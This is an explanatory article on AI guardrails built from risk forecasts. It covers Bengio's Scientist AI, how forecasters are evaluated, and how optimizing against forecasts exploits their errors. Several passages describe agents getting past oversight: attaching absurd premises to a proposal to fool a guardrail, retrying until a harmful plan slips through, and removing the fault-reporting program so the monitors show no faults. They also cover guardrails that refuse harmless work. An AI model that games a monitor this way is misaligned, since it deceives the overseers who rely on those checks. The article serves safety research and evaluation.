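These rules require a system that can produce the theories and calculate the risks, and Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI for this in 2025. One of its two parts generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions. The researchers argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act, and that Scientist AI has no goals and can do nothing except give probabilities.

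When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, it assigns probabilities to several readings of a safety rule as well as to several theories of the world. Suppose the rule is "do not destroy customer records". Under a narrow reading, which has a probability of 70%, the rule covers only the customer database, and the log deletion has a 1% chance of breaking the rule. Under a broad reading, which has a probability of 30%, the rule also covers records of who opened customer files, and the deletion has a 95% chance of breaking it.

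With a 5% limit, a guardrail that used only the more likely reading would allow the deletion. A guardrail that averaged over both readings would put the risk at 29% and block it. The 2025 proposal also describes a stricter version, which blocks an action if it is likely to break the rule under any plausible reading. After blocking an action, the system could hand the task to a simpler AI with narrower powers.

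### Training without rewarding the effects of predictions

A predictor that is rewarded for accuracy after its predictions are public has an incentive to steer events, like the forecaster who announced that a bank would fail. The 2026 paper therefore requires "consequence-invariant" training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no part of its training may depend on what its predictions cause. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy in use, since that could favour a version that made events more predictable. They can include what happens after deployment in a later predictor's data as an ordinary observation. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own predictions by treating those predictions as events imposed from outside.

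The training data also separate facts from claims. Measurements and proofs count as facts, but most text is included only as a record that someone wrote it. If an agent wrote that nobody will miss the logs, the predictor would treat it as a fact that the agent wrote this, without assuming that it is true.

The system compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's institute LawZero, describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system withholds the answer.

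Unlike the 2024 rule, the 2026 rule uses the average risk over theories, so the 60% risk under the third theory in the backup example would count only in proportion to that theory's probability. The overseer can add a safety margin, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be at least as high as the true risk.

Second, it limits the increase in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the increase in probability. A limit of 0.7 lets a risk rise from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, but also from 30% to 46%. The second increase in probability is about 16,000 times as large as the first, so an overseer who cares about expected harm needs a separate limit on the increase in probability.

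#### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above the limit for the whole deployment. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ share × multiplier

The share is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar training error. The multiplier is the largest factor by which training can increase this fraction within a group. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the result depends on arguments that both are small.

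They argue that the multiplier should be small because training doesn't reward causing harm and so shouldn't favor dangerous predictors. The share should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise argues that predictors with their own goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors.

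The paper uses independence only as an illustration, but the number is so tiny almost entirely because of that assumption. A predictor that wrongly learned that gradual flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. If 1% of predictors learned this, 1% could make all 10,000 errors. The paper acknowledges that its argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalizes. It suggests looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Such a search could refute the claim by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

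### Whether such a predictor can be built

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it sets requirements for sorting facts from claims but gives no finished method. The 2025 proposal reports that researchers have tried the underlying techniques only on specialized theories short enough to be written by networks much smaller than the leading AI models. The worst-case rule is even harder to apply, because each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail must search for the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk.

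Proponents reply that the change is smaller than it looks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. The 2026 paper argues that the network designs, data and computing power used for ordinary language models should be enough in principle, though it does not test this. The 2025 proposal says that the training has a single correct solution, so more computing power should bring the predictor closer to it.

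#### When every theory is wrong

If the true theory is missing from the list, the guarantees no longer hold. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the data overall, which may predict rare harm poorly. A theory that describes thousands of ordinary nights perfectly but leaves out old logs could displace a less precise theory that includes them. More data of the same kind would only increase the probability the guardrail assigns to the first theory.

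The proponents respond by allowing theories of any length, including computer programs, so that the list contains every theory anyone could write down. But the predictor still has to find the right one. Bengio and colleagues compare this to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which may leave some peaks undiscovered. They suggest starting the predictor with all existing scientific theories, but those would not help with a private company's backup program.

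A longer list also weakens the worst-case guarantee. In the 2025 proposal, each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior. A true theory that takes 30 bits would have a prior of about one in a billion, so 95% confidence would require α below about one in 20 billion. With α that small, the guardrail would keep many far-fetched theories and block almost everything. The 2024 paper suggests looking for guarantees that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, but leaves this as an open problem.

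#### Premises that are almost impossible

A conditional forecast divides P(harm and X) by P(X). If X is impossible, both are zero and the result is undefined, so training cannot favour one answer over another. If X is very unlikely, small errors can change the answer greatly. For example, if P(X) is one in a billion and P(harm and X) is 0.9 in a billion, the risk is 90%, but underestimating the second figure by 0.8 in a billion would reduce the estimate to 10%. An agent could exploit this by attaching an absurd premise to its proposal, such as the claim that every deleted file will restore itself.

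The 2025 proposal would have the guardrail reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises, or pass them to a person. The cut-off has to be set carefully because a detailed description of an ordinary situation is also unlikely. If a server has 50 independent settings, each on half the time, any exact combination has a probability of about one in 10^15. The guardrail would therefore have to measure how unlikely a premise is compared with equally detailed ones.

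#### Harmless actions that the guardrail refuses

In the bandit experiment, the most cautious settings refused nearly all actions. Nobody has measured how many harmless actions such a guardrail would refuse elsewhere. In the backup example, the deletion is worth $1,000 and has an average expected cost of about $300. If the weights are right, refusing it because of the third theory gives up about $700, which the overseer accepts as insurance against the weights being wrong.

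More data may not solve the problem because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is dangerous. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the guardrail evidence against such theories. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe alternatives to refusing an action. Before an agent installs a software patch, the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system could then allow the patch, require further checks, ask a person or choose a safer option.

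All these rules treat refusal as the safe choice. According to the 2026 paper, the threshold needs separate analysis when doing nothing is also risky. If the server's disk will be full within an hour and the guardrail has refused every way of freeing space, the services will stop. The overseer should have a fallback ready, such as a spare disk.

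## Testing whether forecasts are accurate and change decisions

A risk limit is useful only if the forecasts compared with it are accurate and affect what the agent does. An evaluator can first check how many harmful actions the forecaster catches, how many of its warnings are right, whether its probabilities match the results, and how far ahead its forecasts stay accurate. The evaluator can then change what the forecasts contain and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

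### Accuracy, recall and precision

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 30 of them do harm. A forecaster that never warns is right about the other 970, so it is 97% accurate. Its risk recall, the share of harmful actions it flags, is zero. The table compares this forecaster with one that flags 84 actions. Precision is the share of flagged actions that do harm.

| Forecaster | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
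|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% | 0% | – |
| Warns 84 times | 24 of 30 | 60 of 970 | 93.4% | 80% | 29% |

An overseer who chose forecasters by accuracy would pick the one that never warns. This problem arose in 1884, when John Finley began forecasting tornadoes in the United States. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate. Finley had correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes.

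An AI model can also be more accurate overall than another and still miss more of the high-risk actions. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and asked models to predict the labels. On one part of the test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 labelled 63% of actions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 51%. But o3 caught 43% of the high-risk actions, while GPT-4o-mini caught 65%. Both models are now old, but newer ones can be checked for the same problem.

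A system can achieve high recall by warning about nearly everything. When Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard, two of the reduced versions caught every harmful run on one benchmark but raised false alarms in 74% and 92% of the harmless runs.

Precision also depends on how common harm is in the test. If half of the 1,000 actions were harmful and the forecaster kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would rise from 29% to 93%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of harmful cases than ordinary work, so the evaluator has to recalculate precision using the rate of harm in ordinary work.

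Thirty harmful actions are also too few for a precise estimate of recall. If a forecaster catches 24 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 61% to 92%. Even a forecaster that caught all 30 might miss nearly one in ten harmful actions in the long run.

A warning also has to come in time. Lin and colleagues measured how often a guardrail intervened before the first harmful step. On a benchmark of security risks, DreamGuard flagged 77% of the harmful runs at some point, but only 35% before that step. This measure is strict, because it doesn't count blocking the harmful step itself, which would also prevent the harm. But ordinary recall over a whole run counts a warning as a full success even if it comes after the harmful step.

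### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the actions it gives a 10% risk of harm turn out to be harmful, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the forecaster that warned 84 times gave only three different probabilities and warned whenever the probability it gave was 10% or more.

| Predicted risk | Actions | Harmful | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 916 | 6 | 0.7% |
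| 10% | 54 | 9 | 17% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

If the overseer's limit is 15%, the middle row matters most, because the overseer would allow those 54 actions even though their risk may be above the limit. The evidence that their risk is above the limit is weak, however, because nine or more harms would occur in such a group about 9% of the time even if the forecasts were calibrated.

Calibration is not enough either. A forecaster that gave every action a 3% risk would be perfectly calibrated here, but its forecasts would not help the overseer choose which actions to block.

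An overseer can set the threshold from data instead of relying on the probabilities. Lin and colleagues took a set of harmless runs, noted the highest risk score in each, and chose a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceeded. With 99 harmless runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. New runs of the same kind should then cause false alarms about 5% of the time. The method does not control what share of harmful runs it catches, and its false-alarm rate may not hold for other kinds of runs. DreamGuard raised false alarms in 4% of harmless runs on the benchmark that supplied its thresholds, and in 10% to 29% on three others.

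### Accuracy at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs from two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench contains household tasks with hazards such as water near electrical equipment. Each model received the run up to some point, the next action and, in some versions, the safety rules for the task. It predicted whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule.

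Each forecast concerned a single action. Horizon 1 was the proposed action, horizon 2 was the one after it, and so on, up to horizon 6 in HarnessAudit and horizon 3 in IS-Bench. If an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes it with people's names still in it and then confirms that it has finished, only the forecast for horizon 3, the publication, should be a warning.

For several models, recall fell sharply after horizon 1 while accuracy stayed fairly stable. As in the example of the 1,000 actions, a forecaster that stops detecting danger is still usually right when most actions are harmless. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments, kept fairly steady recall when it predicted later risks directly, and some models' recall recovered at later horizons in the household tasks.

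The researchers also checked whether forecasters identified the right danger, counting a forecast as correct only if it named at least one rule the action broke. This score often fell at longer horizons too. If a forecaster warns about privacy when deleting a log will break the backup, the warning improves its recall, but a reviewer who follows it will check the wrong thing.

### Advisory and binding forecasts

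Zhao and colleagues then had four models act in the same environments under three conditions. In the first, the agent received no forecasts. In the second, forecasts were advisory, so the agent could ask for them and was free to ignore them. In the third, forecasts were binding. A guardrail modelled on SAFEPRED checked each eligible action and blocked it if the predicted risk was too high, so the agent had to propose something else. The same model normally acted and made the forecasts.

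The HarnessAudit scores run from 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to its limits, and the completion score includes credit for partly finished tasks.

| Acting model | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
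| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised the safety score of all four models, but two of them completed noticeably less. Advisory forecasts made two models less safe.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other models as forecasters, so Qwen3.5-27B has three scores without forecasts (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8). These vary by two points, so a difference of that size means little. But advisory forecasts lowered Qwen's safety score by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three forecasters, which is harder to attribute to chance. Binding forecasts from the other two models raised it by only 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own.

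The household results were less favourable. The table shows the percentage of runs that completed the task with confirmed safety and the percentage that completed it at all.

| Acting model | Safely completed: none | Safely completed: advisory | Safely completed: binding | Completed: none | Completed: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 92.6 |
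| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 94.0 |

Only Gemini clearly benefited from binding forecasts, which also required much more computation. The average number of tokens (pieces of text) processed per task was 6.3 times as high as without forecasts in HarnessAudit, and 3.2 times as high in the household tasks.

### Changing what the forecast contains

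Something other than the forecasts could have raised the safety score, so Zhao and colleagues kept the binding guardrail and altered its feedback in HarnessAudit. In four conditions, they removed the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with either irrelevant text or filler of about the same length. In a fifth, they inverted the forecast, swapping warnings and approvals. In a sixth, they replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox.

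| Feedback | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

All three models scored highest on safety when the forecasts were inverted, but they also did very little work. An inverted guardrail blocks every action the forecaster considers safe, which is most of what an agent does, so the agent does almost nothing and breaks few rules.

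The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose a guardrail blocks the 84 actions the forecaster flagged, an inverted guardrail blocks the other 916, and the agent does not replace blocked actions.

| Guardrail | Actions allowed | Harmful actions allowed | Harm per allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Normal | 916 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Inverted | 84 | 24 | 29% |

Each action the inverted guardrail allows is almost ten times as dangerous as before, but the guardrail still looks better than none because it reduces the number of harms from 30 to 24.

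The four changes to the explanation left the forecaster's judgement of whether the action was risky in place. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score was 88.6, higher than with normal forecasts, but its completion fell to 71.9. Qwen could therefore score well on safety without a meaningful explanation, though it probably needed one to find an acceptable way to finish the task. Because the risk judgement remained, this result does not show that the underlying forecast was useless. Gemini scored lower on both measures when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or damaged, so it seems to have made some use of the forecasts' content.

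Without any such control, developers who report a safety gain have not shown that it came from their forecasts rather than from blocking more actions or prompting the agent to reconsider. A useful control, which Zhao and colleagues did not include, would block the same number of actions at random. In the example, blocking 84 random actions would prevent about 2.5 harms, while blocking the 84 chosen by the forecaster prevents 24, so the forecasts account for about 21.5 of the harms prevented. Evaluators should also report completion next to every safety score.

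Forecast content can matter more when a guardrail has been trained to use it. Xiong and colleagues trained a guardrail, JANUS, to forecast and judge together. When JANUS judged without a forecast, it allowed more unsafe runs, and on one benchmark the agent completed 56% of harmless tasks instead of 68%. Part of this loss could have come from the unfamiliar input, since JANUS had always judged with a forecast during training. But unsafe runs became rarer when JANUS received the true future, which suggests that the content itself affected its verdicts.

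#### What the sandbox condition adds

The sandbox removes errors in forecasting an action's immediate effects. If those errors were the main problem, all three models should have become safer than with normal forecasts. Only Gemini did, by ten points. Qwen and GLM scored about the same either way.

For those two, better forecasts of the next step would probably not have helped much, since testing one action leaves later ones unchecked. An agent might test deleting one old log, find no problem, and then delete the rest without considering that the backup needs some of them.

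### Agents that ignore or misread forecasts

When forecasts were advisory, agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of the HarnessAudit runs. They usually changed their next action after receiving one, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a change from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of the relevant cases. In the household tasks, Gemini asked in 16% of runs and GPT-5.6-Terra never asked. Terra's rate of safe completion fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when forecasts became available. Since Terra received no forecasts, the drop must be due to chance or to some effect of offering the tool.

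The recorded reasoning shows some agents treating a forecast as permission. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecaster predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule.

In another run, an agent had to pour water into a mug near a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. Zhao and colleagues describe only four runs in which an agent received a forecast, so these examples do not show how common such failures are.

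*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with nine older models and measured task success instead of safety. In games, navigation and robot tasks, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. Its forecasts were therefore correct, so any failure to benefit had to come from how the agent used them.

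| Model | Success without simulation | Success with optional simulation | Runs in which it simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

GPT-5 did gain from simulation in two games where a wrong move can be hard or impossible to undo. In FrozenLake, where the agent must avoid falling through ice, its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. But most models did worse on average, and forcing them to simulate every action made the results worse still. Some kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Runs with more simulations also tended to fail more often, though this could partly be because agents simulate more on hard tasks.

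Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and several other models used it for fewer than 1% of questions. Models that did use it often used it to confirm a single guess, and the generated picture could make a wrong guess look right. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing each with what the agent observes. An overseer could likewise require forecasts for deleting the logs, compressing them and leaving them alone, so that the agent can compare the options.

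### Testing forecasts of harm that takes months

None of these tests covers a harm like the failed audit. Zhao and colleagues tested horizons of at most six actions, which an agent can take within minutes. Their labels also come from what the agent did next in the recording, so a forecaster might predict a real danger and still be marked wrong because the recorded agent happened to avoid it.

Waiting for the real outcomes would take months or years. An evaluator can instead test the forecaster on past cases with known outcomes, though keeping those outcomes hidden from the forecaster is difficult. For example, a company could list its log deletions from the first half of 2025 and find out which ones led to a failed backup or audit within a year. The forecaster would receive only what people knew on the day of each deletion, and the evaluator would score its forecasts of the consequences one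 day, one month and one year later.

#### Outcomes in the training data

A model may have read about the outcome during training. Evaluators often check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four still did noticeably better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leaked answers even when no answers have leaked.

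Even a partial leak of the outcome can distort the results. Suppose a forecast made without the leak would give a 30% chance that an audit fails, and the audit does fail. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7² = 0.49. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score falls to 0.35² = 0.12, a quarter of what it would be without the leak.

Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. In the first, the evaluator compares a model's error on cases decided just before and just after the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error suggests a leak. In the second, the evaluator also tests an older model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes, and measures how much more the newer model's error rises from the earlier cases to the later ones than the older model's does. This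 works only if both models' legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate.

Well-known accidents, such as the deletion of the PocketOS database, are poor test cases for any model trained after the news reports, because its training data may include the outcome. A company's private records are less likely to be in a forecaster's training data, unless the company trained the forecaster on them.

#### Outcomes in documents and in the choice of cases

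Letting the forecaster search for information creates another leak. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* examined searches limited to pages from before a given date.

This 2026 audit found that Google still returned important later information for 71% of 393 questions, and the answer for 41%. Forecasts based on pages with strong leaks had an average Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for forecasts based on clean pages. One cause of the leaks is that websites update old pages. Company documents change too. After a failed backup, for example, someone may add "never delete logs older than ninety days" to a guide dated 2023. The forecaster should therefore search a copy of the documents saved on the day of the decision.

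*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. If the evaluator starts from a list of accidents, a forecaster can score well by always predicting harm. The company should include every deletion from the period, or a random sample, whatever happened afterwards. The records will still lack outcomes for deletions that a reviewer blocked. If 3% of deletions do harm, the company needs about 1,000 cases to get 30 harmful ones, so several companies may have to pool their records.

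#### Replaying old decisions

Past cases can also show whether forecasts affect decisions. The evaluator can put an agent in the old situation and ask what it would do after receiving the real forecast, no forecast, or a forecast made for a different case. If the agent chooses the same action each time, the forecast had no influence. If a forecast from another case changes its choices as much as the real one, the agent is reacting to the presence of a warning rather than its content. No action has to be carried out, so the test is safe even for permanent deletions, but the evaluator can't observe how a different choice would have turned out.

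Companies can make later tests easier by storing each forecast now, along with everything the forecaster could read at the time. The outcomes won't be known in time to judge this year's forecaster before it is used, but companies can use them to test next year's forecaster on the same cases with the same documents, if its developers keep the outcomes out of its training data.

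## How optimizing against a forecast exploits its errors

A forecaster can accurately predict the results of a company's past actions and still be far too optimistic about the actions that an overseer chooses based on its forecasts. Searching for the plan with the best forecast favours the plans that the forecaster overrates most, even if nobody intends this.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent lists 100 ways to free disk space, each of which would save 10 hours of work. The forecasts of these savings have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 hours and are too high as often as too low. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 hours. If the overseer picks the plan with the highest forecast, that forecast will average about 20 hours, but the plan will save only 10.

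Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper's title is their name for this effect.

The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average largest of 10 normally distributed errors as 1.54 standard deviations, rising to 2.51 for 100 errors and only 6.45 for ten billion. But the gap is proportional to the size of the errors, so a forecaster with half the error would halve it. To get the same effect with the old forecaster, an overseer would have to cut a list of 100 plans to about six.

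The gap also shrinks when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original simulation gives the average disappointment for three options whose estimates have errors of one standard deviation. It is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

A guardrail that lets the agent try again has a similar weakness. Suppose it approves 5% of harmful plans, and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes 20 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

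### Correcting the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what the overseer expected beforehand. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the revised forecast is

α × forecast + (1 − α) × prior average

where

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

and both spreads are standard deviations. In the example of the 100 equal plans, the true values have no spread, so α is zero and every revised forecast is 10 hours.

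Now suppose the plans' true savings average 10 hours with a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster knows much less about one plan than about another.

| Plan | Forecast | Spread of errors | α | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15 hours | 2 hours | 0.8 | 14 hours |
| Novel | 22 hours | 8 hours | 0.2 | 12.4 hours |

The correction reverses the ranking. If both forecasts had the same error spread, the correction would lower both without changing their order. That could still affect the decision, because a plan worth 20 hours might justify a risk that a plan worth 14 would not.

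The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated the same problem with 30 charities. Two equal-sized groups of charities were equally good on average, but the estimates for one group had errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate came from this more uncertain group 93% of the time. Choosing only among the well-understood charities saved nearly twice as many lives. When choosing between the best candidate from each group, the simulated donor was right about 30% of the time without the correction and 75% of the time with it.

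Both spreads were known in the simulation, but in practice people see only the estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Errors that affect all options alike weaken the curse, so a correction that assumes independent errors is too large. Occasional very large errors make the curse worse. Partly because of such difficulties, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not apply an explicit correction, although it multiplies one uncertain estimate, for deworming programmes, by 0.13.

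An overseer with records of earlier forecasts and outcomes can estimate the spread of errors, but those records are little help in estimating errors for new kinds of action. The overseer also has to decide whether the correction is meant to give an accurate estimate for the winning option or to avoid choosing the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method depends on which of these the decision maker wants.

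### When a longer search does harm

So far, the chosen plan has been worse than its forecast, but no worse on average than a plan picked at random. It can be much worse than a random plan if the forecaster makes its largest errors on harmful plans.

Suppose the forecaster is exactly right about 999 in every 1,000 plans, whose values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other plan in every 1,000 destroys records the company needs. Its true value is −20, but the forecaster rates it +5.

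| Plans compared | Chance that the list includes a harmful plan | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −11.5 |

The predicted results keep improving as the search gets longer, while the actual results become disastrous. A test on random plans would still show that the forecaster is 99.9% accurate.

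Not every error makes a longer search harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so searching longer does no harm. A guardrail with a fixed limit could still make the wrong decision, however. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and others in which more optimization could produce steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement.

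#### Experiments with learned rewards

Researchers have measured this effect most carefully with reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against such a model first improved the true reward and then made it level off or fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much further an overseer can optimize with more training data.

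In one experiment, researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true preferences. They trained much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, had each small model pick the best of N, and recorded the large model's reward for the chosen answer.

The best achievable improvement grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theory behind the experiment, 500 times as many comparisons raise the upper limit on the improvement by less than 40%. The same pattern appeared when about a third of the training labels were wrong, although the fit was looser.

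Aouad and colleagues also derive how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They measure optimization by K, the divergence between the new way of choosing answers and the original one. For picking the best of N, K is conventionally calculated as

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. They recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A larger K risks over-optimization, and a smaller one gives up possible improvement.

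This rule describes how K should grow, but not exactly where an overseer should stop. In the experiment, the researchers found the best N using the true reward, which an overseer would not have. The experiment also involved choosing among written answers, so the results do not show how quickly forecasts of a failed audit would become unreliable.

### Policies trained inside a world model

An agent can learn by practising inside a world model instead of the real environment. The practice itself is safe and inexpensive, but training may try millions of simulated actions and reinforce whichever ones score highly in the model, even if those scores are wrong.

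Suppose a world model correctly predicts the effects of 999 server commands but wrongly predicts that one rare command frees space without deleting anything. An agent choosing commands at random would encounter the error once in 1,000 steps on average. An agent trained inside the model could learn to use that command every time, and the model's predictions would then be wrong at every step.

This problem is older than current AI agents. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites robotics research from 1995 on the gap between simulation and reality. It reports that the phrase "model exploitation" became established after a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained agents with recurrent neural networks as world models, and a 2019 paper by Janner and others.

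*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that the problem is almost unavoidable. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. If an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. This holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

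Some of these reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore calculates a safe horizon, within which the model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than a chosen amount in both directions. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the overseer tolerates disagreements of up to 1 in total reward. The safe horizon is then

1 + 1/√δ

where δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action.

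| Largest error (δ) | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 100% | 2 |

If each step is a day, planning for an audit seven months away would require an error below about 0.002%. The error must also be that small for every action, including ones nobody has tried. A model that is completely wrong about one rare command has an error δ of 100%, however accurate it is elsewhere. This limit on how far ahead an agent can plan is for the worst case, so planning may still work over longer periods.

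#### How often it happens

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 163 works available by September 2026. They conclude that planning favors the options with the most attractive predictions, so forecasts that are well calibrated on average may not be calibrated for the plans selected. They also cite experiments in which a model's accuracy at predicting the next step did not reliably indicate how well an agent could act using that model.

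The survey separates two causes of planners exploiting forecast errors, which need different remedies. A model may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, or it may report its uncertainty correctly while the planner fails to use that information. The evidence comes mostly from simulated control tasks. Few of the studies measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the actual risk of the plans chosen with it.

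Exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a task in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and found only small differences. The agent planned over a short horizon and made a new plan after each step, so it had little opportunity to build on an error. The comparison covered only this task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run.

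### Forecasts of what the sensors will show

A correct forecast can also mislead an overseer. Suppose a forecaster learns from a monitoring screen that shows whether each service is working. One plan repairs the disk, and the forecaster correctly predicts an 80% chance that the screen will show no faults next week. Another plan saves space by removing the program that reports faults, and the forecaster correctly predicts a 99% chance that the screen will show none. An overseer who ranks the plans by these forecasts will choose the second one.

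Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrated this problem with the stolen diamond and the screen in front of the camera. Hubinger and colleagues add that an overseer who always picked the plan predicted to show the most happy people could end up with people who only look happy on camera.

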